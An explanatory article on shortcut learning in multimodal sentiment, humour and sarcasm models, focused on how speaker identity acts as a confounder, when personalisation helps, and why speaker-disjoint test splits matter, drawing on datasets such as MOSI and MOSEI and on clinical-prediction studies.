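# Shortcut learning in multimodal models and the problem of speaker identity in sentiment analysis

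## Multimodal sentiment analysis and what a shortcut is

Multimodal sentiment analysis is the automatic estimation of how positive or negative an opinion is from a recording of the person expressing it. The recording is usually a video clip a few seconds long, and the model receives the speaker's words, voice and face as separate types of input, called modalities. The field began with written text and expanded to video because words alone can be ambiguous. *MOSI* (Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues, 2016) gives the example "this movie was different", which could be positive or negative in writing but is clearly negative when the speaker frowns. Humour detection and sarcasm detection use the same kind of clip and similar models, and experiments often include them alongside sentiment analysis.

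These models score well on their standard test sets, partly by using cues that nobody intended them to use. A model may learn that a certain word, tone or type of face tends to go with a negative label in its training clips, and predict from that. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, and it works as long as new clips resemble the training clips. Speaker identity is an especially difficult cue of this kind because a person brings the same face, voice and turns of phrase to every clip, so the cue reaches the model through all three modalities.

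### From a clip to a score

A training example consists of the text $t$, the audio $a$ and the video $v$ of one clip, together with a sentiment label $y$. In the notation of Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, the model is a function $\mathcal{F}_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \mathcal{F}_\theta(t, a, v).$$

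Before training, ready-made tools turn each modality into numbers. *Debiased Multimodal Understanding for Human Language Sequences* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical pipeline. GloVe, a published table of word vectors, supplies 300 numbers for each word. Facet, a face-analysis program, measures 35 facial action units (small muscle movements such as raising a brow), and COVAREP, a speech-analysis program, extracts 74 properties of the voice.

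Video frames and slices of sound arrive faster than words do, so the modalities have to be lined up. A program called a forced aligner matches the transcript to the sound to find where each word starts and stops. *UR-FUNNY* (Hasan, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) then averages the voice and face measurements over the duration of each word. With the feature sizes above, every word ends up with a row of 409 numbers, 300 for the word itself and 109 for how the speaker looked and sounded while saying it. These numbers still carry information about who is speaking, because pitch rises with excitement but also differs between speakers, as does face shape.

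Next, an encoder (a neural network that reads the rows in order) compresses each modality into a representation, a single vector of numbers. The model then combines the modalities, a step called fusion. Sun and colleagues divide existing models by where fusion happens. Early-fusion models mix the features in their first layers, for instance with cross-modal attention, in which the features of one modality set the weights on the features of another. Late-fusion models run separate networks on the words, the voice and the face, then merge their outputs. A last layer turns the result into a score between −3 and +3.

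Training adjusts the parameters until the scores lie close to the labels. Wang, Meghawat and colleagues (2016), in *Select-Additive Learning*, write the model as two parts, $g$, which computes the representation from the features $X$, and $f$, which predicts from that representation. They minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(y - f(g(X;\theta);\phi)\big)^2,$$

where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the two parts. The formula measures the distance between prediction and label. Which cue closed the distance does not enter into it, and most of the trouble with shortcuts starts from that omission.

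### The datasets and the scores

Four datasets recur in this literature. MOSI, collected by Zadeh and colleagues, has 2,199 opinion segments from 93 YouTube video blogs by 89 speakers. Five crowd workers rated each segment from −3 (strongly negative) to +3 (strongly positive), and the label is the average of their ratings. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

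MOSEI is a larger collection labeled on the same scale. *MISA* (2020) reports that it has 23,453 clips from 1,000 speakers on 250 topics. Xu and colleagues use 22,856 of the clips.

UR-FUNNY is a dataset for humour detection. Hasan and colleagues cut 16,514 clips from 1,866 TED talks by 1,741 speakers. Half of the clips are humorous. The labels come from the transcripts, where a sentence counts as a punchline if a laughter marker directly follows it. Recent work, including *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (2025), uses a second version with 9,588 clips, so accuracies on the two versions are not comparable.

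*Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)* (Castro, Hazarika and colleagues, 2019) introduced MUStARD, the smallest of the four, which is compiled from television shows. According to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Text-Centric Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2024), half of its 690 clips are sarcastic, and most come from sitcoms such as *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*.

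Papers report two accuracies for MOSI and MOSEI. Acc7 is the share of clips that a model places on the correct step of a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, and Acc2 is the share it correctly labels positive or negative. Many papers also report the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, Self-MM, a widely used model from 2021, reaches an Acc7 of 41.6% and an Acc2 of 83.9% on MOSI. The humour and sarcasm datasets have only two labels, so guessing would score about 50% on either.

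Acc2 has two versions, one that counts neutral clips as non-negative and one that leaves them out. Sun and colleagues report both, and one model in their hardest test on MOSEI scores 74.59% and 76.41%. The choice of definition alone therefore changes the score by nearly two points, which is more than many debiasing methods gain.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape always appeared in its own pair of opposite corners. Its accuracy fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

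Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training data. An overfitting rule works on the training data but fails on new samples from the same source. A shortcut works on those new samples too but fails on data from a different source, where the intended solution still works. At least three rules pass the ordinary test on stars and moons: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) and judging by location. Testing on more pictures with the same layout would never distinguish these rules.

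Researchers therefore use two kinds of test. An in-distribution test uses data with the same links between cues and labels as the training data, and researchers usually create one by splitting a dataset at random. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data in which those links differ. Xu and colleagues train on MOSI and test on MOSEI, which share a rating scale. Sun and colleagues stay within one dataset and swap clips between two parts until the links between words and sentiment differ enough. For a good OOD test, Geirhos and colleagues also require that the task still have a well-defined intended solution and that current models struggle with it.

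A test can be out-of-distribution for one cue and in-distribution for another. In UR-FUNNY, no speaker appears in both the training and test clips (a speaker-disjoint split), so memorising particular speakers doesn't help a model on the test. But every test clip still comes from a TED talk, so cues common to TED talks work as well as they do in training.

### Spurious correlations and where they come from

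Every shortcut relies on a spurious correlation, a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but not in the data where the model is used. Sun and colleagues found that the word "movie" appears more often in negative clips than in positive ones in MOSEI, so a model can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of a negative opinion.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey led from TU Darmstadt, defines spurious correlations somewhat differently. It calls a correlation between the target and an input feature spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation is perfect. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on what the task is. This matters for speaker identity because an application that will only ever serve one person might reasonably use that person's habits,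 while a model meant for strangers should not, even if the training data is identical.

The survey distinguishes two origins of these correlations. World-induced correlations exist in the world the data come from. Sampling-induced correlations arise from selection bias, when collectors sample that world unevenly. The "movie" link could be either. People who talk about films online may complain more than they praise, or the collectors may have happened to gather more bad reviews than good ones. Sun and colleagues attribute the link to selection bias, but they write that correlations between words and sentiment are so common in the real world that collecting an unbiased dataset is infeasible. The origin makes no difference to the model, since the training clips look the same either way.

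Careful data collection sometimes prevents a shortcut. Several earlier humour datasets took their jokes from one kind of source and their non-jokes from another, so a model could have separated them by source and ignored the humour. Hasan and colleagues avoided this by taking both from the same talks.

A confounder is a variable that influences both the input and the label. In the causal graph $X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, the input $X$ and the label $Y$ are correlated because the confounder $Z$ affects both, even when $X$ has no effect on $Y$. The speaker can be a confounder because their identity affects the words, voice and face in the clip, and can also affect the label if some people in the data mostly praise and others mostly complain.

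Confounding and selection are both sources of spurious correlation in data. A model learns a shortcut when it relies on such a correlation to make predictions. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model never uses.

A model can still learn shortcuts after every confounder is removed. The survey describes a chain $A \rightarrow B \rightarrow C$, in which one can predict $B$ from its effect $C$ until something else interferes with $C$. In sentiment analysis, $C$ could be a smile and $B$ the good opinion that often causes it. A model can infer the opinion from the smile even though the two have no common cause, but the inference fails on a presenter who smiles for the camera.

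According to the survey, many machine-learning papers use "confounder" to mean the misleading cue itself. Wang and colleagues, for example, call wearing glasses a confounding factor, but in the strict sense the wearer is the confounder and the glasses are the cue. The causal remedies depend on the strict sense because they require specifying a variable and averaging over its values.

### Why models learn shortcuts, and why small datasets are exposed

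The intended cues are usually in the data too, so a model could in principle rely on them alone. But standard training favours simple functions, and a single word or a facial feature that never changes is simpler than a combination of wording, tone and expression. Geirhos and colleagues add that the most common loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A spurious cue can also be the better predictor on the training data when the intended cue is noisier. According to the Darmstadt survey, very large networks are even more susceptible to shortcuts because they can use one for most examples and memorise the exceptions.

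Multimodal sentiment datasets are small for the networks trained on them. An average opinion in MOSI has twelve words, which take 3,600 numbers to represent as word vectors, but the standard training set has only 1,284 clips. Wang and colleagues trained on roughly 1,250 MOSI utterances from 62 people, and they warn that in a dataset this small, a trait of a few speakers can coincide with one sentiment. The clips are also far from independent, because each MOSI video contains about 23 opinion segments with the same face and voice and usually the same room.

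Such coincidences arise easily. Suppose that every speaker leans positive or negative with even odds, and that five speakers share some visible trait. All five lean the same way with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or one in sixteen. Among a hundred such traits, all unrelated to sentiment, about six would match the speakers' leanings perfectly by chance. If twenty speakers shared the trait, the probability would drop to about one in 500,000. Real speakers lean by degrees, so these figures are only indicative, but they show that guarding against such coincidences takes more speakers, rather than longer recordings of the same five.

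MOSEI has about eleven times as many speakers as MOSI, so it is much less prone to accidents of this kind. A larger dataset does little to remove links that come from the world or from a consistent bias in collection, because examples of those links increase along with the data. Geirhos and colleagues report that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts, and the "movie" link was found in MOSEI, the larger dataset.

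## When a speaker's identity is a confounder

Speaker identity can only mislead a model about sentiment if the two are associated in the training clips. Wang and colleagues tested for this association in MOSI and rejected the null hypothesis that sentiment is independent of speaker (chi-square test, $p = 1.202 \times 10^{-19}$).

The test uses a table with one row per speaker and one column per sentiment class. If identity made no difference, every speaker would have the same mix of positive and negative clips as the whole dataset, apart from chance. The expected count for speaker $i$ and class $k$ is therefore $E_{ik} = n_i m_k / N$, where $n_i$ is the speaker's number of clips, $m_k$ is the number of clips in the class and $N$ is the total. The test statistic adds up how far the observed counts $O_{ik}$ depart from these:

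$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i,k} \frac{(O_{ik} - E_{ik})^2}{E_{ik}}.$$

A p-value this small makes chance a very poor explanation for the link, but it shows little about how strong the link is, because p-values shrink as clips are added even if the link stays the same. Wang and colleagues don't report the link's strength, but their p-value allows a rough estimate. If the table had two columns and about 90 rows, the statistic must have been about 270, compared with about 90 if speaker and sentiment were independent. That would fit a dataset in which a speaker's share of positive clips typically differs from the overall share by about 15 percentage points. A model given only the speaker's identity would then be right on about six clips in ten, which is better than guessing but far below the 83.9% that Self-MM reaches from the clips.

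### One speaker, one film, one camera

The chi-square test can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the video. MOSI has only four more videos than speakers, so at most four people appear in more than one video. *Tensor Fusion Network for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2017) describes the MOSI videos as YouTube movie reviews, and a reviewer usually talks about one film. Someone who hated the film may produce twenty negative clips. This shows up in the test as a link between the person and negative sentiment, even if the same person would have liked a different film.

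The recording conditions change with the speaker too. Zadeh and colleagues report that the speakers used different cameras and microphones and sat at different distances from the camera, with different backgrounds and lighting. "Speaker identity" in MOSI therefore combines the person, film, room and equipment.

The test also wrongly assumes that the clips are independent. A reviewer who has just called the plot stupid is likely to complain about the ending too. Strictly, the tiny p-value shows only that clips from the same video have similar sentiment, which is a weaker finding than a stable difference between people. On the rough figures above, the 2,199 clips give about as precise an estimate of the overall balance of sentiment as 700 independent clips would. For questions about how people differ, the sample size is closer to 89.

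Researchers would need to record the same people under different conditions to separate the effect of a speaker's identity from other characteristics of their recordings. *Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) adapted lip-reading models to individual speakers using footage from one camera, then tested them on footage of the same speakers from other cameras. Accuracy improved for 60 of 68 combinations of speaker and camera, so the models had mostly learned the speaker's face and articulation rather than the camera's position. The equivalent for sentiment would be a dataset in which each reviewer discusses several films, some they liked and some they didn't.

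The link can still cause errors. The features that go with a speaker, such as face, voice and film title, usually all change at once when a model is applied to someone new, and whatever the model learned from any of them may fail. Distinguishing these features matters when choosing a remedy, because a method that removes every trace of face and voice would still leave the film's title in the transcript.

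### Averages and styles

A model can wrongly learn two different things about a speaker. It can learn the speaker's average sentiment, for example that Ben is usually negative. It can also learn the speaker's style, for example that Ben purses his lips when he is displeased, and then treat pursed lips as a sign of displeasure in everyone.

A simple equation keeps these apart. Let $y_{ij}$ be the sentiment of clip $j$ by speaker $i$, and let $x_{ij}$ be the strength of some cue in the clip, such as a grimace. Then

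$$y_{ij} = \mu + b_i + (\beta + s_i)\,x_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all speakers, and $b_i$ is how far speaker $i$'s average lies from it. The coefficient $\beta$ is what the cue means for speakers in general, $s_i$ is how much its meaning differs for speaker $i$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else.

A model only has to recognise the speaker to exploit $b_i$. It may be able to do so from a catchphrase or the name of the film in the words, from the pitch, accent or microphone sound in the audio, or from the speaker's face shape or glasses in the video. These cues can stay the same when the speaker's opinion changes.

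DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, studied models that predict people's mood from phone data. They found that guessing each person's own average explains over 80% of the variance in some mood measures. A model can therefore score well on such measures without detecting any change in how a person feels. The measures are self-reports collected over weeks, so the figure doesn't carry over to short opinion clips.

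### The glasses example

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a made-up dataset in which everyone who wears glasses happens to express negative sentiment. To add numbers, suppose Ana has 50 clips, of which 40 are positive, and doesn't wear glasses. Ben also has 50 clips, but only 10 are positive, and he wears glasses in all of them. The rule "glasses mean negative, no glasses mean positive" is right on Ana's 40 positive clips and Ben's 40 negative ones, or 80 of the 100 clips.

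Now apply the rule to people for whom glasses and sentiment are unrelated. If a share $g$ of the clips show glasses and a share $p$ are positive, the rule's accuracy is

$$g(1-p) + (1-g)p,$$

which equals 50% whenever half of the clips are positive, however many people wear glasses. For a new speaker who wears glasses and is positive 70% of the time, the rule is right on only 30% of clips. Tossing a coin would be better.

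Suppose a second rule, based on wording, is right on 75% of any speaker's clips. If a model could learn only one of the two rules, training on Ana and Ben would favour the glasses rule, and testing on a random split of their 100 clips would appear to confirm that choice. If Ana and Ben had each been positive in 25 of their 50 clips, the glasses rule would have scored 50% and training would not have favoured it.

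It matters that MOSI has so few repeat speakers because Ben's first video would be the same whether he is a habitual complainer or merely disliked one film. If he is a habitual complainer, the rule will be right on about 80% of the clips in his next video. If he merely disliked one film and now reviews one he likes, with 40 positive clips out of 50, the rule will be right on 20%.

### When a grimace means displeasure in one person

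Balancing the labels within each speaker removes the averages $b_i$ but leaves the styles $s_i$. Xu and colleagues give examples from MOSI of these styles misleading a model in all three modalities. Three speakers tend to use the words "but" and "just" when they are being negative, and a model trained on such clips misjudged a fourth speaker who used them differently. The model also treated a grimace and pursed mouth, seen in two of the speakers, and an agitated tone, heard in two, as general signs of negative sentiment. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

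In *Learning Language and Multimodal Privacy-Preserving Markers of Mood from Mobile Data*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2021) analyzed the typing and app use of 17 adolescents who had reported their mood often enough to be included. The word "yes" was associated with good moods in nine users and bad moods in one, while "yeah" was associated with good moods in five and bad moods in seven. Some emojis were also associated with good moods in some users and bad moods in others.

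Some cues are less personal. In *Multimodal Sentiment Intensity Analysis in Videos*, the journal version of the MOSI paper, Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues (2016) found that raters across the dataset scored clips with a smile or a nod as more positive and clips with a frown or a head shake as more negative. In the equation, a smile has a large $\beta$, while "yeah" has a small $\beta$ and large differences $s_i$.

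Research on emotion in speech suggests that differences in how speakers express emotion can make a model much less accurate on new speakers, even when the speakers' average labels are similar. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested seven model configurations from five papers, once on a random split with the same speakers in training and test clips, and once on only new speakers. Accuracy was between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points lower on new speakers across 21 pairings of model and dataset. In the three main datasets, every actor performs every emotion, so recognising the actor gives little clue to the label.

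Baah-Mensah and Owusu describe the loss as speaker memorisation. But the models could not have reached 80% or 90% accuracy on these datasets from identity alone. They more likely learned how each actor sounds when angry or sad, which is style in the sense used here.

The largest drops overstate the effect. Four of the configurations trained on altered copies of the recordings, such as pitch-shifted ones, and the random split could put copies of the same recording in both the training and test sets. A configuration built on wav2vec2, a pretrained speech network, used no such copies. Its losses were smaller but still substantial, at 6.9 points on a dataset with ten speakers, 14.0 on one with 24 and 25.7 on one with only four.

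More speakers help here too, as they do against chance coincidences. If a model learns the meaning of a cue from $n$ equally represented speakers, its estimate of $\beta$ is off by the average of their personal differences $s_i$. The typical size of that error is $\sigma_s/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_s$ is the spread of the differences in the population. Four times as many speakers would halve the error, while more clips of the same speakers would not reduce it. *Audio2Face-3D* (2025), a project that animates digital faces from speech, similarly found in practice that adding speakers to the emotion model's training data improved generalisation much more than adding clips per speaker.

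### Should a model ignore who is speaking?

The examples so far suggest that a model should ignore identity altogether. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The model's task is to judge the sentiment expressed in a clip.
2. The words, voice and face in the clip settle what that sentiment is, so knowing the speaker adds nothing.
3. The model will serve people outside the training data, whose averages and styles differ from those of the training speakers.
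4. A model can discard identity without discarding expression.

If all four hold, using identity can only hurt. For MOSI, the second premise is true almost by construction. The crowd workers had instructions to rate the speaker's sentiment, not their own opinion of what the speaker said, so the label is a stranger's reading of a few seconds of video. The adolescents studied by Liang and colleagues rated their own mood from 0 to 100 each morning, and a stranger might not be able to infer that rating from their typing.

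The fourth premise is doubtful in general, since a measurement such as pitch reflects both identity and expression. Liang and colleagues measured how suppressing identity affected mood prediction by adding noise to the parts of a model's representation that were tied to particular users. With text, keystrokes and app use together, the F1 score for mood fell only from 59.61 to 58.48, while accuracy at identifying the user from the representation dropped from 71.47% to 34.49%. With keystrokes alone, the mood score fell from 51.43 to 42.48. Apparently, removing identity information did little harm to mood prediction when the model had other evidence of mood, but much more when it had only typing rhythm.

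### The same user every day

The third premise fails for a product that serves the same person every day. In that setting, a model that knows the user's habits often does much better:

| Study | Task | Personalised model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Comparison of Personalized and Generalized Approaches to Emotion Recognition* | Three emotion classes from wearable devices | 95.06% | 66.95% and 67.65% |
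| *Wireless Sensing Technology Combined with Facial Expression to Realize Multimodal Emotion Recognition* | Four emotions, 15 people | 85.5% | 74.25% |

In the wearables study, only one of the two general models had training data from the person it was tested on. Including that person's data made almost no difference, so the gain came from fitting a separate model to each person. *Mood Prediction of Patients With Mood Disorders by Machine Learning* likewise found that personalised predictions of mood over the next three days were 23.8% more accurate on average than general ones.

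Accuracies like these can make a personalised model look better than it is, because it may have learned only the person's usual state. DeMasi and colleagues therefore propose a measure called user lift, which is how much lower the model's error is than the error from always guessing that usual state. They trained models on phone location data from two groups at American universities and found no significant lift in any of six comparisons. For stress among students, the constant guess was wrong on 29.19% of days and the best personal model on 29.09%. For happiness in the other group, the model's error was 18.67%, compared with 16.51% for the guess. About 77% of the studies that DeMasi and colleagues reviewed did not compare their models with such a personal baseline.

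Ihori, Yamane and colleagues (2025) make a better-controlled case for personalisation in *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*. They recorded 800 Japanese speakers, each of whom performed 50 utterances for each of seven emotions, reading text unrelated to the emotion. Every speaker therefore has the same mix of emotions, and the words don't indicate which emotion is being performed. A language model extended to take speech as input received a few labelled utterances from a new speaker along with the one to classify. With up to two examples, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points whichever emotions the examples showed, and the largest gain in any setting was 8.2 points. Because every speaker has the same mix of emotions, these gains must come from something other than the speaker's usual state, and the speaker's style is the most plausible source. The gains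 are also far smaller than the gaps in the table.

Personalisation can also make a model less accurate for other people. In the lip-reading experiments, one form of adaptation raised the error rate on 50 other speakers by 8.27 points on average, more than it lowered the rate for the person it was meant for. A lighter form raised it by 0.98 points. A fully personalised model could therefore be a poor choice for a device that a family shares.

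Models fitted to individuals do not always keep their advantage. *Applying AI in the Context of the Association Between Device-Based Assessment*, a review, describes a stress study in which such models did better at first, but the general model overtook them as more data came in.

### Speakers from another culture or language group

The second premise is weakest for groups that express sentiment differently from the speakers in the training data. All MOSI speakers use English, most are between about 20 and 30 years old, and their videos come from the United States or the United Kingdom. A model trained on MOSI learns what a raised voice means among these speakers.

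Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on MOSI and tested it on MOUD, a set of Spanish opinion videos. Using all three modalities, it classified 53.1% of the MOUD clips correctly, barely better than chance. It was right on 71.5% of clips from new speakers within MOSI and 61.1% of clips from another set of YouTube opinion videos.

This result can't be attributed to culture alone. The Spanish transcripts had to be translated into English, and the datasets differ in recording quality and processing. The drop on the other YouTube dataset shows that changing datasets lowers performance by itself.

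But if part of the gap does come from different ways of expressing sentiment, hiding the speaker's group wouldn't make the model neutral, because it would still interpret everyone by the habits of the majority in its training data. Giving the model the speaker's group, or better, a few examples from that speaker, could help it interpret the same cue correctly. In a related point, Ihori and colleagues warn that methods that remove individual differences may reduce accuracy for speakers who are far from typical.

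### When raters judge some people more harshly

The argument also depends on the labels measuring the speaker's sentiment. If raters hear one kind of voice as angrier than another, even when the speakers are equally angry, the speaker's identity affects the label through the rater, and a model trained on those labels will learn the same bias.

Averaging over raters reduces a bias only if they don't all share it. If one of five raters scores a certain group of speakers half a point too low, the average label is off by 0.1. If all five do, it is off by 0.5. A high agreement score, such as MOSI's 0.77, doesn't rule this out, because raters with the same bias agree with each other.

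When a speaker's identity is a confounder, ignoring it might be right and still lower the measured accuracy, because the test labels contain the same bias. This is a real concern in predicting personality traits from video, the task studied in *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, two white women in the training data have high agreeableness scores, and the model wrongly gives a high score to a third who isn't agreeable. The paper's method for reducing the influence of age, gender and race reached 92.11% accuracy on a dataset of personality as perceived by viewers.

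They also report improvements of 6.57% in equal opportunity and 7.97% in demographic parity. Demographic parity compares how often a model gives favourable predictions to different groups. Equal opportunity makes that comparison only among people whose labels are favourable, so any bias in the labels affects it, as it does accuracy. Of these three measures, only demographic parity doesn't depend on the raters' judgments, but it counts real differences between groups as unfair.

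Disagreement between raters is sometimes worth keeping. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) argues that emotion recognition is subjective and that differing opinions need not be merged into one label. Its models predict individual raters' judgments and are trained on a speech dataset with more than 10,000 raters. Here the rater's identity is useful, because a model that has it can treat a harsh rating as one person's view instead of a fact about the speaker.

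### When identity is a nuisance, a signal or both

A speaker's identity is a confounder when a model will be used on new speakers and someone who doesn't know the speaker could judge the label from the clip. MOSI-style sentiment analysis of new speakers meets both conditions. The training speakers' average sentiment scores are irrelevant to a new speaker, and their ways of expressing sentiment are misleading unless many other people share them.

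A speaker's identity is a useful signal when the same person uses the system repeatedly, the model has some labelled examples of that person, and the cues mean something different in that person than in most people. To show that identity helps, the personalised model must beat both the general model and a constant guess of the person's usual state.

In many applications, speaker identity is both a confounder and a useful signal, because a speaker's average sentiment can mislead a model while their style of expression helps it interpret what they say. A mood monitor that relies on its user's average will report that the user feels as usual even on the bad days it is meant to detect. But it may also need to account for the fact that this user types "yeah" when things are going badly. Information about the speaker can help even when a system encounters each speaker only once. *Audio2Face-3D*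 reports that a single neutral recording of a new user noticeably improves emotion recognition, presumably because it shows what the person's voice is like at rest. A model that discards all information about the speaker also loses this baseline.

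## Testing whether a model depends on who is speaking

A test can't show whether a model relies on the speaker if the same people appear in its training and test clips. MOSI has about 25 clips per speaker, so a random split that uses 80% of the clips for training puts about 20 of each speaker's clips in the training set and about five in the test set. If a model has learned to predict negative sentiment for a speaker who mostly complains, it will be right about most of that speaker's test clips, and its score will be easy to mistake for skill at judging sentiment.

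*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini et al., 2017) gives a small medical example. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and each person is recorded ten times. If the 40 recordings are split at random into training and test sets, a model can diagnose all of them correctly, because it can learn that anyone who walks at 0.4 is the slow healthy person. If the model is tested on people it has never seen, it will misjudge the slow healthy person and the fast patient, and its accuracy will drop to about 50%.

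A speaker-disjoint split puts all of a person's clips in either the training set or the test set, so the model is tested only on people it was not trained on. Researchers can hold out one person at a time, hold out groups in turn, or set aside a fixed group. The survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) describes these options for recordings of brain activity.

Testing on held-out speakers corrects the score but doesn't change the model. A model that learned from Ana and Ben that glasses mean a negative opinion will score low on strangers, but it will still apply that rule. In a published debate about the medical study, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) also argues that a different split can measure the effect of a confounder but can't remove it. The model improves only if researchers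 act on the lower score, for instance by choosing the model that is most accurate on held-out speakers.

### Familiar and new speakers in sentiment and emotion recognition

Cambria, Hazarika and colleagues (2017) compared the two kinds of test in *Benchmarking Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*. They wrote that most research in the field at the time let the same speakers appear in both training and test data. They used MOSI, MOUD's Spanish reviews, and IEMOCAP, in which ten professional actors converse in pairs and the model has to recognise one of four emotions. The scores are F1 scores averaged over the classes.

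| Modalities | IEMOCAP, speakers overlap | IEMOCAP, new speakers | MOSI, speakers overlap | MOSI, new speakers | MOUD, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 66.20 | 51.52 | 64.00 | 57.14 | 53.70 |
| Face | 60.30 | 41.79 | 62.11 | 58.46 | 47.68 |
| Words | 67.90 | 65.13 | 78.00 | 75.16 | 48.40 |
| Words and voice | 78.20 | 70.79 | 76.60 | 75.72 | 57.10 |
| Words and face | 76.30 | 68.55 | 78.80 | 75.06 | 49.22 |
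| Voice and face | 73.90 | 52.15 | 66.65 | 62.40 | 62.88 |
| All three | not reported | 71.59 | 78.80 | 76.66 | 67.90 |

On IEMOCAP, a model that uses voice and face together loses almost 22 points when tested on new speakers, while a model that uses only words loses less than three. The loss for words may be understated, because Cambria and colleagues held out one actor at a time, which left the other speaker's lines from that actor's conversations in the training set.

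The losses on MOSI are much smaller, at about two points for all three modalities. MOSI has nine times as many speakers, and its models get most of their accuracy from the words. Cambria and colleagues give no measure of spread for these scores, so a two-point loss could be partly due to chance.

Ray, Mishra and colleagues (2022) also compare "speaker-dependent" and "speaker-independent" models in *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm*, but they use the terms differently. Their dataset, MUStARD++, extends MUStARD to 1,202 clips. They noticed that certain characters make most of the sarcastic remarks, so they gave one version of the model a code for the speaking character. Both versions used the same split between training and test clips.

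The best F1 score for detecting sarcasm was 70.2 without the speaker code and 70.3 with it, while on the original MUStARD clips the code raised the score from 72.0 to 74.2. For identifying the emotion behind a sarcastic remark, the code lowered the score from 33.3 to 30.1 when the model used only words, and raised it from 26.1 to 30.1 when the model used voice and face. Ray and colleagues prefer to leave the code out because it could bias the system towards sarcasm. But leaving it out doesn't make a model independent of the speaker. A model that can already recognise Sheldon by his face and voice gains little from a code that identifies him, so it may rely heavily on identity even if adding the code barely changes its score.

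The terms have yet another meaning in *MIND-EEG* (2025), which recognises emotions from electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Its "subject-dependent" accuracy of 92.21% comes from training and testing on data from one person at a time, and its "subject-independent" accuracy of 74.79% comes from testing on new people. The difference reflects both the benefit of a personal model and the difficulty of new people, so it doesn't measure how much a random split of pooled data would inflate the score.

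Some recent models lose little accuracy on new people. *Hypergraph Multi-Modal Learning for EEG-based Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2025) combines EEG, sound and video from 42 people. Its model's accuracy was 73.96% on people left out of training, 4.25 percentage points lower than on people included in training. Accuracy fell more with EEG alone, which suggests that sound and video compensated for differences in brain signals between people.

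A large drop on new speakers can have causes other than the speaker. One of the speech models tested by Baah-Mensah and Owusu fell from 80.43% to 49.55% on new speakers in EARS, a dataset with 107 speakers, and they conclude that the problem isn't confined to small datasets. However, they used 749 clips covering seven emotions, an average of seven clips per speaker. If each speaker recorded each emotion once, the model could never have trained on one angry clip by a speaker and been tested on another. It could have trained on an altered copy of the test clip, though, and such copies probably explain much of the drop.

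Even a speaker-disjoint split can leak information about the test speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu cite a published speech model that reached 75.7% on new speakers when its designers rescaled the features with statistics from the whole dataset, and 84.3% when they used each speaker's own statistics, including those of the test speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu count the higher figure as leakage. It would be a fair estimate for a product that has several unlabelled recordings of each new user, but not for one that must classify a new user's first sentence.

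### Evidence from clinical prediction

Medical studies have most directly measured the effect of testing a model on people it was trained on. Saeb and colleagues used phone-sensor recordings of 30 people who each sat, stood, lay down, walked, and climbed and descended stairs. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to recognise the activity. With a random split, the error was about 2% however many people they included. With a subject-disjoint split, it was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% as they trained on more. Everyone performed every activity about equally often, so the model could not predict the label from identity alone. The random split must have lowered the error by letting the model learn how each person moves, which is the equivalent of a speaker's style.

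Saeb and colleagues also simulated patients, which allowed them to compute the true error on new people. In their simulation, feature $n$ of record $r$ from person $s$ is

$$x_{srn} = a\,h_s + b\,u_{sn} + c\,v_{srn} + d\,\varepsilon_n.$$

Here $h_s$ is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, $u_{sn}$ is a trait that stays the same in all of a person's records, $v_{srn}$ varies from record to record, and $\varepsilon_n$ is specific to the feature. Raising $b$ makes people differ more in ways unrelated to the disease. In small groups this greatly increased the error on new people, but it hardly changed the error from a random split because almost everyone's traits were already in the training data. On ten further simulated people, the true error was close to the subject-disjoint estimate and far above the random-split estimate.

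Saeb and colleagues then reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phone and wearable sensor data, and found that 28 used random splits. The median error was 5.6% in papers with random splits and 13.0% in the others. The papers studied different conditions with different sensors, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

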